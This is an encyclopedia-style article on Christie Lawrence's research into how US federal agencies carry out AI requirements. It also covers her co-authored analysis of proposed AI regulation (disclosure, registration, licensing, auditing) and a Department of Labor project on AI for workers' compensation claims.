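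A later review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, supported part of the study. GAO examined the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that only five had given comprehensive information about every use they reported. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two had listed systems they later decided were not AI, as might be expected when the definition is unclear. GAO also found that the Department of Commerce had fully carried out its duty to plan for technical standards and that the General Services Administration had set up its AI center. Lawrence and colleagues had coded both as implemented.

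Stanford researchers used the method again to track President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which gave agencies about 150 tasks. Stanford HAI credits the new tracker to HAI, RegLab and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and Lawrence's part in it is unconfirmed. The tracker uses the three types of requirement from the 2023 paper but codes tasks more precisely, with an "in progress" label for partial work and separate columns for the White House's account of each task and what outsiders could verify.

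The two accounts sometimes differed. In January 2024 the White House reported that the Department of Commerce had carried out an instruction to make developers of the most powerful AI systems share safety test results. The Stanford team marked the instruction as in progress, because the department had not disclosed which companies had to comply and the task required ongoing work. The team last updated its implementation data in June 2024, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

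### The duties since 2025

The duty to publish inventories has a firmer legal basis than it did when the white paper came out, because Congress wrote a similar requirement into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. A president can no longer end it by revoking an order. OMB's Biden-era guidance memo came more than two years after the deadline in the AI in Government Act and lasted only until April 2025. It is unconfirmed whether the federal job category for AI specialists exists in 2026.

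Agencies now have more AI requirements to follow. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025) identified 94 in federal laws, executive orders and guidance. Lawrence and colleagues had tracked 45 in three documents, so the totals are not directly comparable.

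## Work on AI regulation and on agencies' use of AI

Lawrence's study of federal agencies dealt with rules already in force. She and ten co-authors then examined whether rules that Congress was still debating could work. As a student, she also advised the Department of Labor on using AI responsibly in its own decisions.

Neel Guha, Lawrence and colleagues first set out the argument about regulation in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief that HAI published in November 2023. The full version, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, appeared in the George Washington Law Review in December 2024. Guha was studying for a law degree and a computer science doctorate at Stanford. He and Lawrence share equal authorship credit on the brief and are listed as lead authors of the article, with Ho as corresponding author. Neither version includes a breakdown of who wrote which part.

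### The regulatory alignment problem

In AI research, the alignment problem is that an AI system may not advance human goals and values. Guha and colleagues argue that regulation has a similar problem, which can take two forms. In a "regulatory mismatch", a rule's objective or the behavior it produces fails to serve the value behind the rule. In a "value conflict", lawmakers want two conflicting things and have not recognized the tradeoff between them.

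Their example of a mismatch comes from hiring. Federal guidance treats a selection rate for a protected group below 80 percent of the majority group's rate as initial evidence of discrimination. Companies often make hiring software meet this ratio by removing information that correlates strongly with traits such as race or sex. If that information includes the best predictor of job performance, the software may meet the ratio but choose worse candidates, which is not obviously fairer.

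Values can conflict, as when protecting privacy makes it harder to detect bias. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the personal data that agencies collect, but an executive order on racial justice required them to check their programs for disparities. Twenty-one of 25 agencies reported that data problems hindered this work. RegLab had earlier run into the same problem at the IRS.

The authors also ask whether the technology a rule would need exists and whether agencies could carry out the rule. They do not consider whether Congress would pass it.

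Guha and colleagues are skeptical of rules that single out AI when the danger lies elsewhere. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four possible pandemic pathogens. Guha and colleagues found similar information on Wikipedia and suggested that stricter control of laboratories might do more good. The comparison is weak evidence because it used chatbots from 2023 and doesn't show that Wikipedia would help a novice as much as a chatbot, only that it covers the same topics. The case for controlling laboratories is stronger because it doesn't depend on where an attacker gets information.

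### Disclosure

Disclosure rules require developers, or organizations that use AI, to publish information about their systems. The inventories that Lawrence had studied are one example.

Laws can require information that nobody has. Federal guidance asks developers to outline a project's potential risks in advance, but they may be unable to predict them. Other proposals call for explanations of individual decisions, but researchers disagree on how to evaluate such explanations. Someone also has to check what companies publish. For example, American food regulators stopped randomly testing nutrition labels years ago, which leaves the labels' accuracy largely up to the food industry.

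Disclosure can also backfire. A rule that demands explanations may lead developers to use simpler, less accurate models. In several studies of conflicts of interest, advisers who disclosed a conflict then gave more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable rejecting it.

In one case from Lawrence's earlier research, even an incomplete AI inventory was useful because outsiders could identify what was missing. The Department of Homeland Security had added its facial recognition system for travelers to its inventory by August 2024, after academic researchers pointed out the omission.

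### Registration

Under a registration rule, developers give information to the government, which may keep it private. Most proposals would ban the use of unregistered models. Some proposals cover only the most advanced models, while others cover models used in sensitive fields such as law enforcement.

Officials need a clear test for which models to include. There is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, so many proposals use a model's size or the computing power used to train it. But better methods can give a small model the abilities of a larger one, and users can add abilities after release through further training or by connecting the model to other software. Developers may also build models that fall just below the threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that the restrictions did not cover.

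If the threshold is too low, the register may overwhelm its staff. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held more than 120,000 of them when the authors checked. Enforcement is also difficult. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55 percent broke federal reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone.

Much of what the public knows about large models comes from academic and open-source research. If registration burdened those researchers, the government could end up knowing less. But a simple register would let officials tell when two reports of harm concerned the same model.

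### Licensing

A licensing rule prohibits an activity until the government approves it. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licenses for "sophisticated general-purpose" models and for high-risk uses of AI. An independent oversight body would grant a license only to companies that described their models, tested them before release, managed their risks, reported incidents and accepted audits.

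This would require a new agency or a large expansion of an existing one. At least eight agencies already regulate AI in fields such as medical devices, lending and self-driving cars. A new body would have to take over some of their powers or coordinate with them. It would also compete with them for the few AI specialists willing to work in government. Lawrence's earlier study had found that a shortage of these specialists caused agencies to miss deadlines.

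The agency would then need eligibility criteria. One advocacy group's draft bill used a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, as a sign of an advanced model. Developers could evade thresholds based on computing power by building several smaller models and combining their outputs. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham wanted to license companies with large sales and many users, but their bill would probably not have covered OpenAI just before it released ChatGPT.

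Testing before release is even harder. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars crash, but a foundation model, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks, has no single use for a test to imitate. Developers also update their models often. Requiring a new license for every update would slow repairs, but without that requirement, the license might soon cover a very different model from the one that passed.

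The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already licenses some AI. It approved its first AI medical device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. It has begun to explore plans that let manufacturers get certain future updates approved in advance, though these don't cover use in a new setting or patient group. This record is evidence against the general claim that AI licensing is infeasible. It mostly supports licensing specific uses through an agency that understands them, since medical devices, unlike general models, have a defined purpose.

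Finally, licensing could entrench large firms, which can withstand delays and compliance costs that would stop a small competitor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft both supported licensing, and Guha and colleagues warn that such advocates may benefit from it. If only a few companies can build advanced models, fewer outsiders can look for faults, so licensing could make the public less safe.

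The authors' evidence from other industries is mixed. They cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new medicine to market, but that figure covers all research and development, not just approval. Some studies of occupational licensing found that it raised prices or reduced employment, while others found that the quality of service improved when states began to license health care occupations.

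### Auditing

Audit rules require someone to verify that an AI system meets a law or standard. The auditor may work for the developer, a customer or an independent firm.

Auditors need agreed standards, but AI mostly lacks them, and they can take decades to develop. The federal standards agency and the FBI began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, but visa offices and US airports did not all collect ten fingerprints until 2008. Without clear standards, auditors may reach different verdicts on the same system. In one study, health inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation.

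New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software before anyone had settled what such an audit should include. Officials delayed enforcement twice because so many people commented or asked for clarification.

An auditor also has to be independent. In randomized trials, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when the government, rather than the company under inspection, paid them. AI companies can also restrict what an auditor examines. Guha and colleagues write that HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised a successful civil rights audit but appears to have severely limited its scope. Readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the results. Such an audit can do harm by giving customers unwarranted confidence.

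### Recommendations

The paper's first recommendation is a system for reporting harm from AI, with mandatory and voluntary reports. An agency would collect cases such as a misdiagnosis by medical software, pass them to the responsible regulator and look for gaps in the law. The FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration already run similar systems. Reporting needs less expertise than licensing because officials would not have to decide in advance which models are dangerous. Its weakness is that something usually has to go wrong before there is anything to report, which may be acceptable for a faulty diagnosis but not for a pandemic.

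They also recommend independent audits under government oversight. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of accounting firms. They admit that this model is imperfect, since the board expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits it inspected in 2022.

Third, they would strengthen existing agencies instead of creating a single AI regulator. They also want lawmakers to address conflicts between goals such as fairness and privacy, because a law with only general principles would leave companies and officials to resolve them. They concede that if Congress tries to settle the details, it may pass nothing.

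### The case for a register

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author of the article, had proposed a national register of large AI models in July 2023 with the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large their most advanced models were, what data and computing power they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew about. They would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. Hadfield (2026) argues for the register again in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*.

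Hadfield's answer to the problem of thresholds is that the line in the original proposal was meant to mark the limit of the government's knowledge rather than the point where danger began. The proposal set it just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model available, and officials would move it as the technology changed. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model had a valid registration, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. These checks would reduce the burden on the government and reach foreign developers who wanted American customers.

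The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both think the government knows too little about advanced AI, and Guha and colleagues endorse "lightweight registration" as a complement to incident reports in their brief. They differ more on enforcement. Hadfield would let officials suspend a registration, which could quickly stop the sale of a dangerous model.

That power would make the register much more like a licensing system. Officials would need standards for deciding when to suspend a model, and experts to apply them. Suspension might also do little about a model that companies had already downloaded, and Hadfield leaves open whether the rules should cover purely internal use. The plan is more convincing as a way to gather information than as a way to shut models down.

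When Hadfield wrote in early 2026, the United States had no registration system specifically for AI. President Biden's executive order, by then revoked, had required developers to notify the government when they trained very large models. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by mid-2025. Disclosure has made some progress in California, which has a Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In September 2026, Stanford HAI published recommendations on how the state should implement the act.

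### Workers' compensation at the Department of Labor

Lawrence's work with the Department of Labor concerned a narrower use of AI. The department decides whether federal employees who get hurt at work should receive cash payments and medical care. Its examiners may have to read large volumes of medical records for each claim.

On Stanford Legal, Ho said the project grew out of research for the 2020 report on federal agencies' use of AI. The team had spoken to the head of the Medicare appeals office, who later moved to the Department of Labor and wanted Stanford's help. RegLab built a system that finds evidence in medical records to support a claim and leaves the decision to the examiner. Ho said the system improved the accuracy of decisions in a trial, but he gave no figures.

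Lawrence worked on the policy advice that followed, which concerned responsible AI practices. She said that there were, by some estimates, more than 100 principles for AI, such as fairness and accuracy, but that they gave an agency little guidance on what to do.

One practical question was which data to use for training. A model trained on the department's past decisions, the easiest choice, would learn their mistakes. If examiners had often rejected valid claims for back injuries, the model would learn to reject them too. It would still look accurate when tested on other past decisions, because those would contain the same mistake. Lawrence said that existing decisions contained many errors, and that sometimes the best predictor of a claim's outcome was who decided it.

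RegLab and the department therefore considered having senior examiners decide some old claims again. The examiners would correct errors and mark the information that should have determined the outcome. The model could then learn from better decisions, and the department could see how often the original examiners had been wrong.

The method depends on the judgment of senior examiners, who may share habits or disagree among themselves. Having several of them decide the same claim separately would help reveal this, but it would also take up the time of the people an agency can least spare. Ho described how states hired thousands of people to handle unemployment claims during the COVID-19 pandemic, which took experienced staff away from deciding claims.

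### Procurement and the advisory committee

Lawrence cited Senator Gary Peters's estimate that about half of the AI in government comes from private companies.

She acknowledged that inflexible laws, budget cycles and old computer systems make it harder for agencies to buy AI, but put much of the blame on culture. In her view, procurement officials are often too cautious and misunderstand what the law requires. They could contact companies earlier to learn what AI can do, and make more use of quality assurance surveillance plans, which set out how an agency will check a contractor's work.

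Lawrence also thought that procurement had too little status and wanted procurement staff to join discussions with chief AI officers. In her view, people who wanted an agency's most senior jobs had not usually gone into procurement. She cited no evidence on careers, so this is best read as an informed opinion.

She was "a little bit optimistic" because AI had drawn attention to these problems. Ho had seen some of that interest when 2,300 federal employees came to an online class on AI for which he had expected about 32 procurement officials. He put more emphasis on technical expertise, without which an agency may struggle to tell a useful product from "AI snake oil". Lawrence agreed.

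The podcast does not specify what Lawrence did to support Ho's work on the National AI Advisory Committee. The law review article reuses short passages from a guide to AI regulation that one of the committee's working groups published in July 2023. One of the article's authors drafted the guide, according to a footnote that does not name the author. Guha and colleagues also quote a passage about the shortage of staff from the committee's first annual report, which found that the Justice Department's program on civil rights and AI listed one attorney and had requested 24 full-time employees.
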